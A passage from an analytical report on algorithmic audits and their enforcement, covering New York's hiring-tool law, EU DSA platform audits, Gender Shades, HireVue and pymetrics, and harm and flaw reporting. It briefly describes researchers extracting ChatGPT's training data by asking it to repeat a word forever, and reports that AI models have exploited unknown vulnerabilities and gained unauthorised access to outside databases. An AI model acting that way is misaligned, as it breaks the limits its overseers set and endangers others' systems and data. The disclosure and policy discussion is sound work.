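DCWP mostly waited for complaints. To see where complaints went, the state auditors made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The auditors made only 12 test calls, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), so the true failure rate could be well above or below 75%. The post also reports two real complaints in two years.

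DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified as publishing audits, and found one problem. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DCWP's staff had not used the agency's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

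This effectively rechecked the regulator's work, and honest disagreement alone can't easily explain a difference of one against 17. Still, these were possible violations, and the agency declined to investigate all of them fully.

The choice of companies was a bigger weakness than the missed problems. The list included only companies that had published something, so the 32 on it were probably among the more careful employers in the city.

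DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to explain how to complain, train its staff, keep better records and get technical help from the technology office. It also agreed to use more interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. But it would not study why so few people complain, or set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt give the most detailed account of this response. Their firm sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their main findings match DLA Piper's.

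The agency defended its approach by saying that it lacked resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It may well have lacked resources, but the lack of evidence is a weak defense, because an agency that waits for complaints will see little evidence if its complaint line loses most of them.

Sources disagree on whether DCWP could have done more. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed. The Comptroller has the better case because DCWP reviewed the 32 companies without needing a complaint about each one. Its commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

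Enforcement may be changing under Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and became commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies, reports that the agency now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its early priorities. The firm tells clients to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. It is unclear whether the city has yet fined anyone under the hiring law.

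### The fine and the cost of an audit

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so a year of daily use could cost up to $546,500 ($500 + 364 × $1,500). (Wright and colleagues give $547,500, which is the total if the higher rate applies to the first day too.) Even at the lowest rate, the 364 later days would cost $182,000.

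Failing to notify a candidate is a separate violation. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that it was unclear whether the city would count every candidate separately. If it did, an employer that already had a violation and then failed to notify 2,000 applicants would owe between $1 million and $3 million.

If an audit costs $50,000, an employer facing the worst-case fine of $546,500 would save money by buying one if it expected more than about a 9% chance of paying the fine. The real chance was probably far lower. If 200 employers were breaking the law by staying silent, and the city received one complaint a year and charged the full fine every time, each employer would have a 0.5% chance of paying and an expected fine of about $2,700. The city might also charge only for the first day. The employer would then pay $500 or less and could buy the audit it had put off.

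On these figures, the main problem was the low chance of having to pay a fine, rather than the size of the maximum fine. Doubling the maximum would raise the expected fine to about $5,500, still much less than the price of the audit. Raising the chance of payment from 0.5% to 10% would make the audit the cheaper choice, which is consistent with deterrence theory.

### Which step failed

The law's first failure was its scope, which weakened everything that depended on it. Candidates cannot usefully complain about a missing audit if they don't know whether the law requires one, so a system that relies on complaints will receive very few. Wright and colleagues propose defining the tools by their purpose, so that any program that scores or ranks job seekers needs an audit, however the employer says it uses the score. They also propose that employers file their audits in one place and in a common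 format.

Detection also failed, and here DCWP could have done better under the existing law. It could have asked large employers whether they used such tools and, if so, why they thought the law did not apply. Employers could still have lied, but they would have had to commit to an explanation that an investigator could check.

Notifying candidates would probably have achieved little even if every employer had complied, because candidates had no other options. The penalty was adequate as written, but employers had little reason to expect to face it.

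Fixing scope and detection would produce more audits, but an employer could still publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum ratio, even though any number would be somewhat arbitrary. A minimum would give auditors a standard that a tool could fail. It would also give employers more reason to choose flattering data, so the city would need someone to repeat the auditors' calculations on the original records.

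## Europe's yearly audits of very large online platforms

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's law on the largest online platforms, publishes a list of the services that must have an audit. Anyone can therefore see which services have failed to publish a report, something that was impossible under New York's hiring law.

The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok, X and Google Search. These services must let the public search their advertisements, give researchers access to public data, protect minors and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Every year they must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, including risks from the algorithms that choose what users see.

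### What the law requires

Article 37 of the DSA makes each of these companies pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year. The European Commission adopted the detailed rules in October 2023. These rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), define the auditor as an organisation that the audited company has contracted.

The EU's Digital Services Act has some safeguards for these audits. The auditor must not sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit. It cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to its premises and all relevant data, and answer the auditor's questions.

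For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Unless the overall opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a deadline. The company then has a month to respond in an "audit implementation report". It can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures. It must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit.

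The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA. A negative audit does not automatically trigger a fine, because the Commission must first investigate and reach its own decision, though it can take the audit into account, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex. Until then, the company decides whether to correct the faults the auditors found.

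### Results of the first two rounds

Companies published the first 19 reports in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG wrote 17 of them. X instead chose a consultancy, FTI Consulting, whose *Independent Audit* (2024) was the most critical of the 19. Every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact (2026), a Dutch journal.

The second round of audits, in late 2025, produced 23 reports. The overall opinion was negative for 19 platforms, positive with comments for Snapchat, and fully positive for Stripchat, a pornography site. KPMG lists the other two, Facebook and Instagram, separately. The shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published no audit report by December 2025.

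The overall opinions provide little information, because one late transparency report can count as much as a failure to protect children. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative. According to KPMG (2026), the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG, which is itself one of the auditors, calls this a steady improvement, but the negative share can also fall when auditors become more lenient or stop judging the duties that companies are most likely to fail.

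### Benchmarks that companies set for themselves

Many of the DSA's duties depend on vague words. For example, platforms must act on some complaints "without undue delay" and suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Someone has to define these words before an auditor can test compliance. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* examined most of the first-round reports and found that auditors largely left the definitions to the platforms.

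In Facebook's audit, EY used the text of the law verbatim as its criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. Facebook defined "without undue delay" as 72 hours for certain complaints. Its threshold for "frequently" started at seven violations in a year, after which it would block the user in the country concerned for 24 hours. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no case in which EY told Meta that a definition was inadequate.

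Suppose two platforms each take 60 hours to deal with a complaint. The one that set itself a 72-hour limit passes its audit, while the one that set a 48-hour limit fails. The stricter platform would do better in its next audit if it relaxed its limit. Deloitte's *Spotlight on the year 1 DSA audit outcomes* confirms that platforms interpreted the same terms differently.

The auditors can point to the Commission's rules, which require them to base their criteria on information from the company, including its benchmarks. Holznagel replies that this can only mean using compatible measurements. Otherwise, he argues, the auditor checks whether a company follows its own reading of the law, when Article 37 requires checking whether it follows the law itself. He accepts that auditors would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, but thinks this would help regulators settle on a standard.

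Holznagel has the better reading of Article 37. Still, an accounting firm has little to gain from being the first to define "frequently", and the Commission could solve much of the problem by publishing some numbers itself.

Auditors can miss faults that a court would recognise. The DSA requires platforms to offer a feed without profiling. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting once a user had chosen it, but the auditor, EY, reported no problem. The Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom then took Meta to court and won an order to change the design (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*).

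### What auditors declined to judge

The Commission's rules require auditors to analyse whether a platform has diligently identified its systemic risks and whether its measures against them are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Most auditors did something closer to a compliance audit than to this adequacy assessment. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed how all 19 first-round reports handled these duties and found that auditors mostly checked whether the company had a documented process and had linked each risk to some countermeasure.

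Platforms must carry out an extra risk assessment before they launch a feature that could have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. None of them said whether the company they audited should have done an extra assessment for any feature it had already launched. To say so, they would have had to decide what counts as critical.

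Auditors were just as cautious about algorithms. EY compared the documentation and code of YouTube's recommendation systems with YouTube's public descriptions of them, but stated that it gave no assurance on the systems' "design, operation, and monitoring." KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn.

The largest gaps were in areas where the Commission had opened an investigation. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. Both sets included the main duties on systemic risk and the protection of minors. The European Contact Group, an association of large accounting firms, had advised its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases because the Commission might have evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

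Holznagel argues that nothing in Article 37 allows auditors to skip a duty for this reason. Companies can remove confidential material from the published version, and EY itself said that Meta had cooperated fully. The auditors do have a point about the evidence, because the Commission generally keeps its files secret, as Fabbri notes. But they could still report what they found in the company's own records, as FTI did for X while an investigation was open. Investigations can last for years, so under the accounting firms' approach, the duties that a company is most likely to be breaking can go unaudited for just as long.

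### X from one audit to the next

FTI gave X its report on 27 August 2024. One of its recommendations concerned the archive in which the public can search X's advertisements.

1. **Finding.** FTI noted that users could search only one EU country at a time and that the alternative, a file of all the data, was becoming too large to use. It still rated the archive "positive with comments".
2. **Recommendation.** X should allow searches across several countries and consider deleting old data from the file.
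3. **Response.** In X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), dated a month later, the company refused. It said that the Commission was investigating the archive and might interpret the law differently from FTI.
4. **Next audit.** X replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. In BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the firm gave no conclusion on the archive because of the same investigation.
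5. **Decision.** In December 2025, more than 15 months after FTI's report, the Commission found that the archive broke the law. The one-country limit was among its reasons.

X's other responses varied with the cost of the change and whether the Commission was investigating. In the table, "passed" means BDO's conclusion was "positive" or "positive with comments".

| FTI's finding in 2024 | X's response | BDO's conclusion in 2025 |
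|---|---|---|
| Contact forms for EU authorities hard to reach | Fixed | Passed |
| No clear explanation of what matters most in recommendations (negative) | Updated its help page | Passed |
| Weak age checks (negative) | Refused | Passed |
| No established process for spotting deceptive design (negative) | Refused, partly because of the investigation | None |
| Risk assessment not rigorous enough (negative) | Refused because of the investigation | None |
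| Measures against risks ineffective (negative) | Refused because of the investigation | None |

The age checks are the hardest result to explain. FTI objected that X accepted whatever age a user entered. X replied that few of its users were minors, that it would wait for the Commission's guidelines, and that the technical standard FTI recommended would require it to collect more personal data. The law gave X some support, since it does not require platforms to collect extra data to determine which users are minors. X may have improved its checks before BDO's audit, or BDO may have applied a lower standard. BDO states that X is responsible for interpreting the law and developing the benchmarks.

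BDO's report on X covers 75 requirements. BDO passed 51 and gave no conclusion on the ten under investigation. For the other 14, which cover events that had not occurred during the year, it checked only the design of X's procedures. The overall opinion was negative, but it would have been "positive with comments" without the ten requirements that BDO could not judge.

X's negative conclusions therefore fell from at least eight to none in a year. Three of the eight disappeared because BDO declined to judge those duties. X had made or promised changes on most of the others. The fall in negative conclusions across all platforms may have similarly mixed causes, so it is weak evidence that platforms are complying better.

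Of the 19 platforms audited twice, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Albert thinks X chose a firm, BDO, that it could expect to withhold its opinions. X's motives are unknown, and the DSA limits how long a company can keep the same auditor. But BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, whose position was public, so X could easily have predicted the result.

FTI also had trouble getting the access it was legally entitled to. It reduced its planned tests of some duties because X's experts were not available. X treated some material as legally privileged and showed FTI only a small sample of the list of terms advertisers cannot use to target people.

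### Comparing the audits with the Commission's findings

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, its first fine under the DSA. It did not publish the decision, but a committee of the US House of Representatives released it in January 2026. Fabbri's analysis of the text lets readers compare the Commission's three findings with FTI's conclusions.

The Commission found that X's blue checkmark deceived users. Under X's earlier owners, the mark meant that the company had confirmed a user's identity, but X now gave it to paying subscribers after a review averaging 53 to 79 seconds. FTI had also given X a negative conclusion on deceptive design, but in its summary it objected that X had no established process for finding such designs and did not mention the checkmark as an example.

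The Commission found several problems with the advertising archive beyond the one-country limit. Users could not search by an advertisement's content, funder or target audience. X made them wait three minutes and 20 seconds for every result, even an empty one. A French research institute found that the archive contained only 58% of the advertisements that a sample of French users had seen. FTI had concluded that the archive held all the required information.

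FTI missed the third breach, giving X a positive conclusion on researchers' access to public data. According to the Commission, X approved no applications through its new form before 26 January 2024, and by May 2024 it had rejected 95.8% of applications. This all happened during the year FTI was auditing. The Commission had announced its preliminary view on all three breaches in July 2024, about six weeks before FTI finished.

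The Commission relied on X's answers to its questions, outside studies and its own tests of the website. Fabbri notes that researchers without confidential data could reproduce most of its results, so secret evidence does not explain the difference. An auditor could have timed a search or counted rejected applications.

Later cases are harder to compare because the auditor had given no public conclusion. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment, which it regards as a particularly serious kind of breach, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu 200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). In November it told TikTok to change its feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital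 Services Act* (2026) reports its preliminary finding, announced in December, that Meta had failed to assess and limit the risk of scam advertisements. The Commission said that Meta had identified this risk, but that it remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly assessments.

| Commission's finding | Status | Auditor's earlier conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| X: misleading checkmark | Final | Negative, for a different reason |
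| X: advertising archive | Final | Positive with comments, noting part of the fault |
| X: researchers' access to data | Final | Positive |
| Temu: risk assessment | Final | No published audit by December 2025 |
| TikTok: harmful feed | Preliminary | None on systemic risk in the first round |
| Meta: scam advertisements | Preliminary | None on systemic risk in the first round |

No auditor had clearly reported the same fault as a breach in any of the six cases. Six cases are too few to estimate how often auditors miss faults, and the Commission chose which companies to investigate. TikTok and Meta can still contest the preliminary findings, and courts can overturn the final ones. The comparison also leaves out FTI's toughest conclusions, on X's handling of systemic risks, because the Commission was still investigating that handling when it fined X.

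A regulator can demand much more than an auditor can, as the aftermath of Temu's fine shows. Temu had to submit an action plan, which the Commission accepted in October 2026. The company must now analyse the risks specific to its marketplace and use reliable metrics to test whether its measures work, with an interim assessment due within four months, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). FTI had recommended similar work to X two years earlier, but X could decline.

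### Who could punish an auditor

There is no public record of anyone sanctioning an auditor over a DSA audit. The 6% fine applies to platforms. Under Articles 67 and 74, the Commission can demand information from auditors during an investigation and fine them up to 1% of their turnover for a misleading answer, but it cannot use this power to punish a careless audit.

Because Article 37 places the audit duty on the platform, the Commission could act indirectly by deciding that an audit with large gaps does not satisfy that duty and fining the platform. Companies would then have a reason to avoid auditors who leave things out. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may skip duties under investigation, according to Albert.

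National regulators of the accounting profession can punish some of these firms. Britain's regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in November 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X. But these regulators mainly supervise financial audits, and FTI is a consultancy. Nobody routinely repeats a sample of the auditors' tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, so a regulator that wanted to act would first have to find the bad audits. So far, FTI has lost the most visible client, after writing the most critical report of the first round.

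## Case evidence: published audits, harm reports and participation

X could replace FTI after a critical report, but companies have no such power over auditors they did not hire. In 2017 two computer scientists, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They had no contract with any of the three companies and used the programs as any outside developer could. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported error rates of at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and up to about 35% for darker-skinned women. The same products were later tested again, which is unusual for an AI audit.

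### Naming the companies

Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed a procedure from computer security, in which whoever finds a flaw gives the manufacturer time to fix it before telling the public. They sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, with the company names removed. The New York Times published the results with the names in February 2018.

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the first audit's test in August 2018, adding Amazon and a small company, Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference in error rates between the groups a program served worst and best.

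| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

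All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points.

The comparison with the unnamed companies is only suggestive. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. Amazon's gap may have been 31 points in both years, or it may have fallen to that from 50 points in 2017. The companies named in the first audit were not chosen at random. Raji and Buolamwini added Kairos because it had responded publicly to that audit, so it was not an unaffected control. The sample was only five companies, and Buolamwini was measuring the effect of her own work.

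The companies' own statements are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. IBM's came 66 days after it received the paper, which is short enough that the company may already have been working on an update. The other two companies took about six months.

In the repeat test, Raji and Buolamwini measured a 17% error rate for IBM's program on darker-skinned women. IBM had reported 3.5% on its own copy of the test, but it had counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99% confident.

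The repairs may not have gone beyond the task that the auditors tested. In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (*Saving Face*, 2020) tested programs from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. By then, public audits had covered Microsoft and Amazon but not Clarifai. On guessing sex, Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of half a point or less, while Clarifai had a gap of 19 points. But on guessing age, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points. Age is harder to guess and all three programs did badly at it, so larger gaps are not surprising. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if companies fixed only the problems that public audits had exposed.

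People still disagreed about whether anyone should use facial recognition after its accuracy improved. In June 2020, during protests against police racism, IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. The audits had given campaigners evidence, but the protests better explain the timing. IBM's attempt to reduce the accuracy gaps also created a new problem, because it built a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

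Other audits may attract less attention. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), Raji called it "a bit sad that we rely so much on public outcry". She said people can see a photograph and understand what it means for a program to get it wrong, but bias in an algorithm that sets interest rates is harder to relate to. A company that uses such an algorithm may have little to lose from a published audit with equally bad results.

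### HireVue's audit

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and computer games. In 2020 it hired ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's firm, to audit one use of the software, a set of ready-made tests for graduates and other early-career applicants. The tests scored applicants on qualities such as adaptability and teamwork. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an interview, and the lowest-ranked were rejected.

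According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the auditors asked HireVue's staff, a client, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants how the tests could fail them. They then ranked these concerns with HireVue and agreed on steps to address them. They reviewed documents about HireVue's bias testing but, as Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* points out, did not analyse its data or models themselves.

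ORCAA concluded that the tests "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also wrote that its work was "not a comprehensive audit" and that it had taken HireVue's word on the progress of the fixes. In January 2021 HireVue quoted the favourable conclusion in a press release, and several news outlets accused it of misrepresenting the audit. HireVue replied that the release had specified the audit's narrow scope and that the report was public. Brookings says that HireVue put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement. Both accounts could be true if readers had to accept conditions before downloading the report.

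The company and its auditor also described the audit's scope differently. HireVue's chief data scientist told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to study a single use and that they had picked a representative one. ORCAA said that the chosen use was not necessarily representative and that it had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" one. O'Neil, the person best placed to correct her client's account, said she could not comment on the audit.

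It is hard to tell how much the audit changed. Of the 20 steps ORCAA lists, HireVue had started or finished six before the audit and completed four since, while ten were in progress or planned. The four completed since the audit included clearer instructions and free practice tests for some students.

Another of the four changed how applicants were scored. HireVue had been setting aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech. The audit prompted HireVue to look into this, and it found that minority applicants' videos were set aside more often because they gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap. Nobody reported whether the applicants did better or worse without a human reviewer.

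The audit deserves little credit for HireVue's best-known change, dropping its analysis of applicants' faces, although the two became news at the same time, as in Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021). ORCAA records that the change began before its work. In VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, HireVue's chief executive attributes the change to bad press and an internal review.

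### The pymetrics audit

The company pymetrics also sells tests for job applicants. It claimed that every model it released satisfied the four-fifths rule, with an impact ratio of at least 0.8. In 2020 it paid researchers at Northeastern University to check this claim.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* describes how Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues tried to stay independent while auditing pymetrics. The university received all the money as a grant before they delivered any findings. They kept their tests secret from the company. The contract gave pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem privately, after which the auditors could publish it. Christo Wilson, the lead auditor, posted the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report on a public page called *Algorithm Audits*.

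The researchers had much deeper access than ORCAA had used. They read the source code, examined seven completed client projects and worked with the full data from one. They found that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and did not use race or sex to train the models. They also tried to get a biased model through using manipulated data from an imaginary client, and failed every time.

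The researchers did find that an employee could skip the bias test and upload a model anyway, because nothing in the software prevented it. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee, which the researchers thought gave reasonable protection.

The audit was thorough within a narrow scope. The researchers had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. Suppose a model passes 50% of white men, 45% of white women, 45% of Black men and 35% of Black women, in groups of equal size. Women pass at 84% of the rate of men, and Black applicants at 84% of the rate of white applicants, so the model complies with the rule. Yet Black women pass at only 70% of the rate of white men. The researchers also did not examine whether the games predict job performance.

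Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. The paper states that they contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports that other researchers in the field still wrote an open letter criticising pymetrics for marketing the work as a "third-party audit". The objection was fair under the field scan's definition because the company had paid for the audit, though the Illinois act now uses the term much as pymetrics did.

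| | HireVue | pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Consultancy | University researchers |
| Evidence | Documents and interviews | Source code, data, documents and demonstrations |
| Scope | One use of one product | Five questions about one product |
| Who could publish | HireVue released the report | The auditors, after 30 days |
| Main dispute | How HireVue described the result | The label "third-party" and the company's co-authors |

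Both companies chose and paid their auditors, so payment alone does not explain why one audit went so much deeper. Brookings notes that the university researchers had other sources of income, while ORCAA depended on clients. That may matter, but so may the contract, the auditors' skills and how confident each company was of passing. Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

### How often audits lead to accountability

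Birhane and colleagues looked for patterns across many more audits. They collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, some of them commentary on auditing, and examined a selection of organisations outside universities. They then recorded what followed the audits, counting almost any result as an impact, from fines and lawsuits to media coverage.

| Who did the audit | What followed | Example |
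|---|---|---|
| Academics | Often unclear | Withdrawal of a large image collection used to train AI |
| Journalists | Regulatory action, lawsuits, changes to systems | End of a liver transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients |
| Civil society groups | Court victories, bans, media coverage | Court order against algorithmic welfare cuts in Idaho |
| Law firm acting for affected people | Systems reversed or halted | End of an algorithm that graded British school-leavers |
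| Government bodies | Fines, standards | £12.7 million fine for TikTok over children's data |
| Consultancies | Mostly unclear or unstated | ORCAA's indirect influence on a White House policy document |

They conclude that audits achieved more when they named a specific target, made specific demands and involved the people at risk. These choices seemed to matter more than whether the audit came before or after a system's release. They also noticed that academics rarely wrote about consequences. Among papers that audited a product, model or algorithm, only 14% used the word "accountability" in their abstracts.

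The comparison between academics and journalists is somewhat unfair to the academics. The academic sample included every suitable paper the researchers could find at the conferences they searched, while the journalism came from ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most successful outlets in the field. Comparing the two best university laboratories with every news story about an algorithm might have favoured the academics. Academic work may also take longer to have an effect.

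The impacts are also uneven. Birhane and colleagues list a £17 million British fine against the face-recognition company Clearview AI. The regulator first proposed that amount but imposed about £7.5 million in 2022, and Clearview appealed.

Their study does not report what percentage of audits led to a change, but they describe such impact as "fairly uncommon" in AI overall. Kun summarises the same study as showing that audits outside academia "often result in significant sanctions and changes". That may be true of the prominent organisations in the study's sample, but it is not evidence about the average audit.

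Well-known audits are a biased sample because successful audits are more likely to become well known. Suppose 10 out of 100 audits lead a company to change something, and the press reports nine of those 10 but only nine of the other 90. Readers will hear of 18 audits, half of them successful, when the true success rate is 10%.

Some successful audits also go unreported. Verma and colleagues note that most AI audits are internal and not always public. Amazon, for instance, discovered that its CV-sorting tool was biased against women and shut it down without telling the public. A Reuters reporter found out later. The well-known cases could therefore overstate or understate how often audits work, depending on how many internal fixes go unreported.

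A single case can still show that something is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is. The follow-up to Gender Shades shows that companies can greatly reduce an accuracy gap within months without a court order. HireVue's case shows that a company can advertise the most favourable sentence of an audit while the auditor stays silent.

### From a harm report to a new audit

An audit describes a system at one moment. Harm incident reports can show what the system does to people afterwards, although many auditors surveyed in the field scan did not use them.

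In the benefits example, suppose the agency wrongly freezes the payments of a woman with three part-time jobs. A useful report would identify the tool, the date and the decision. It would also describe the harm, such as a missed rent payment, and anything that might explain the error, such as her having several employers. She will not know her fraud score or which version of the tool produced it, so the agency has to add those details.

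The agency should then restore her payments, and the vendor should check whether the tool has made the same mistake with other claimants. A regulator, or someone else without a stake in the answer, also needs to see all the reports together and decide whether the last audit is still reliable. If only the vendor receives the reports, the company that would pay for a repair decides whether there is a pattern.

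Confirmed wrongful payment freezes could trigger a new audit once they exceed a legal limit. Suppose the last audit found that the agency froze payments for 4% of honest claimants in every group over a year, and the law allows a rate for claimants with several jobs of up to one and a half times the rate for other claimants, or 6%. If 2,000 honest claimants have several jobs, the limit is 120 wrongful freezes a year. If appeals confirm 130 by June, the agency has exceeded the limit, provided that the rate for other claimants has not risen. Incomplete reporting does not change this conclusion, because any missing cases would only add to the 130.

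A lack of harm reports cannot confirm a clean audit, even though harm reports can prove one wrong. If only five people complain, the tool may be working well, or claimants may not know that an algorithm was involved, or their complaints may get lost, as most of the test calls in New York did.

Twitter's photo-cropping tool shows how users' reports can lead to an audit that no law requires. Users noticed that its previews seemed to favour white faces. Independent researchers and Twitter's own team then confirmed the bias, and the company stopped using the tool for most previews, according to Verma and colleagues. In 2021 Twitter published the code and offered prizes for finding further harms. Anyone could see a badly cropped photograph and post it, but a claimant cannot see other claimants' scores, so her complaint looks like an isolated mistake until someone combines it with others.

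Several public databases try to combine reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, collects them mostly from news stories. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than the year before. That increase could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more press interest, and the database does not count how often people used the systems. It also cannot make a company respond. It is useful for learning what kinds of failure to test for, but it is a poor measure of how often they happen.

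### Reporting flaws before they hurt anyone

Researchers often find a flaw before it has caused any known harm. In 2023, a team got ChatGPT to reveal parts of its training data, including personal details, by asking it to repeat a single word forever. The researchers told OpenAI in August and gave the company 90 days before publishing their results in November. Buolamwini and Gebru had also given notice of their results before publishing them.

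There is no general arrangement for doing this with AI. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues describe what can go wrong. A researcher may not know whom to tell, may break the company's terms of service by testing the model, and may discover that other companies' models have the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues propose three remedies:

- **A standard form.** Researchers would record which system and version they tested, what happened, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates.
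- **Broader disclosure programmes.** Companies would accept reports about more than security bugs and promise not to take action against people who test in good faith.
- **A coordination centre.** It would pass each report to every developer and user of AI that the flaw may affect.

The proposal relies on experience with software security, where such programmes are common. Software companies can often reproduce a bug exactly and fix it with a patch, but an AI model may give a harmful answer only once in a hundred attempts, and people may disagree about whether it is harmful. The form helps with reproducing the answer by making researchers record how they got it. It helps less with disagreements about harm, because companies set the policies that define a violation. Even a good report doesn't oblige the company to fix anything.

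Some US states have begun to require reports from developers themselves. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within a fixed time. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing the law, notes that AI models have already exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Its contributors say California still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and they consider how to sort reports an important early choice.

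The state does not have to publish its first summary of the reports until 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many developers have reported incidents or whether any report led to a new assessment. The law also mainly covers catastrophic risks, so a wrongly frozen benefit payment would not count as an incident.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

People file harm reports after something has gone wrong, but participation is supposed to let them object earlier. Amsterdam tried this with Smart Check, an algorithm that scored welfare applications to decide which ones the city should investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the attempt using interviews, city documents and several versions of the model, which the city released to journalists after a public records request.

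Caseworkers were already choosing whom to investigate, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong, so city officials hoped that the model would help them investigate fewer people and find more errors. Its designers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. They left out sex, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose decisions people can inspect.

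In autumn 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. After the council commented, the city reduced the number of facts the model used and removed age. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project. It argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights, and that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

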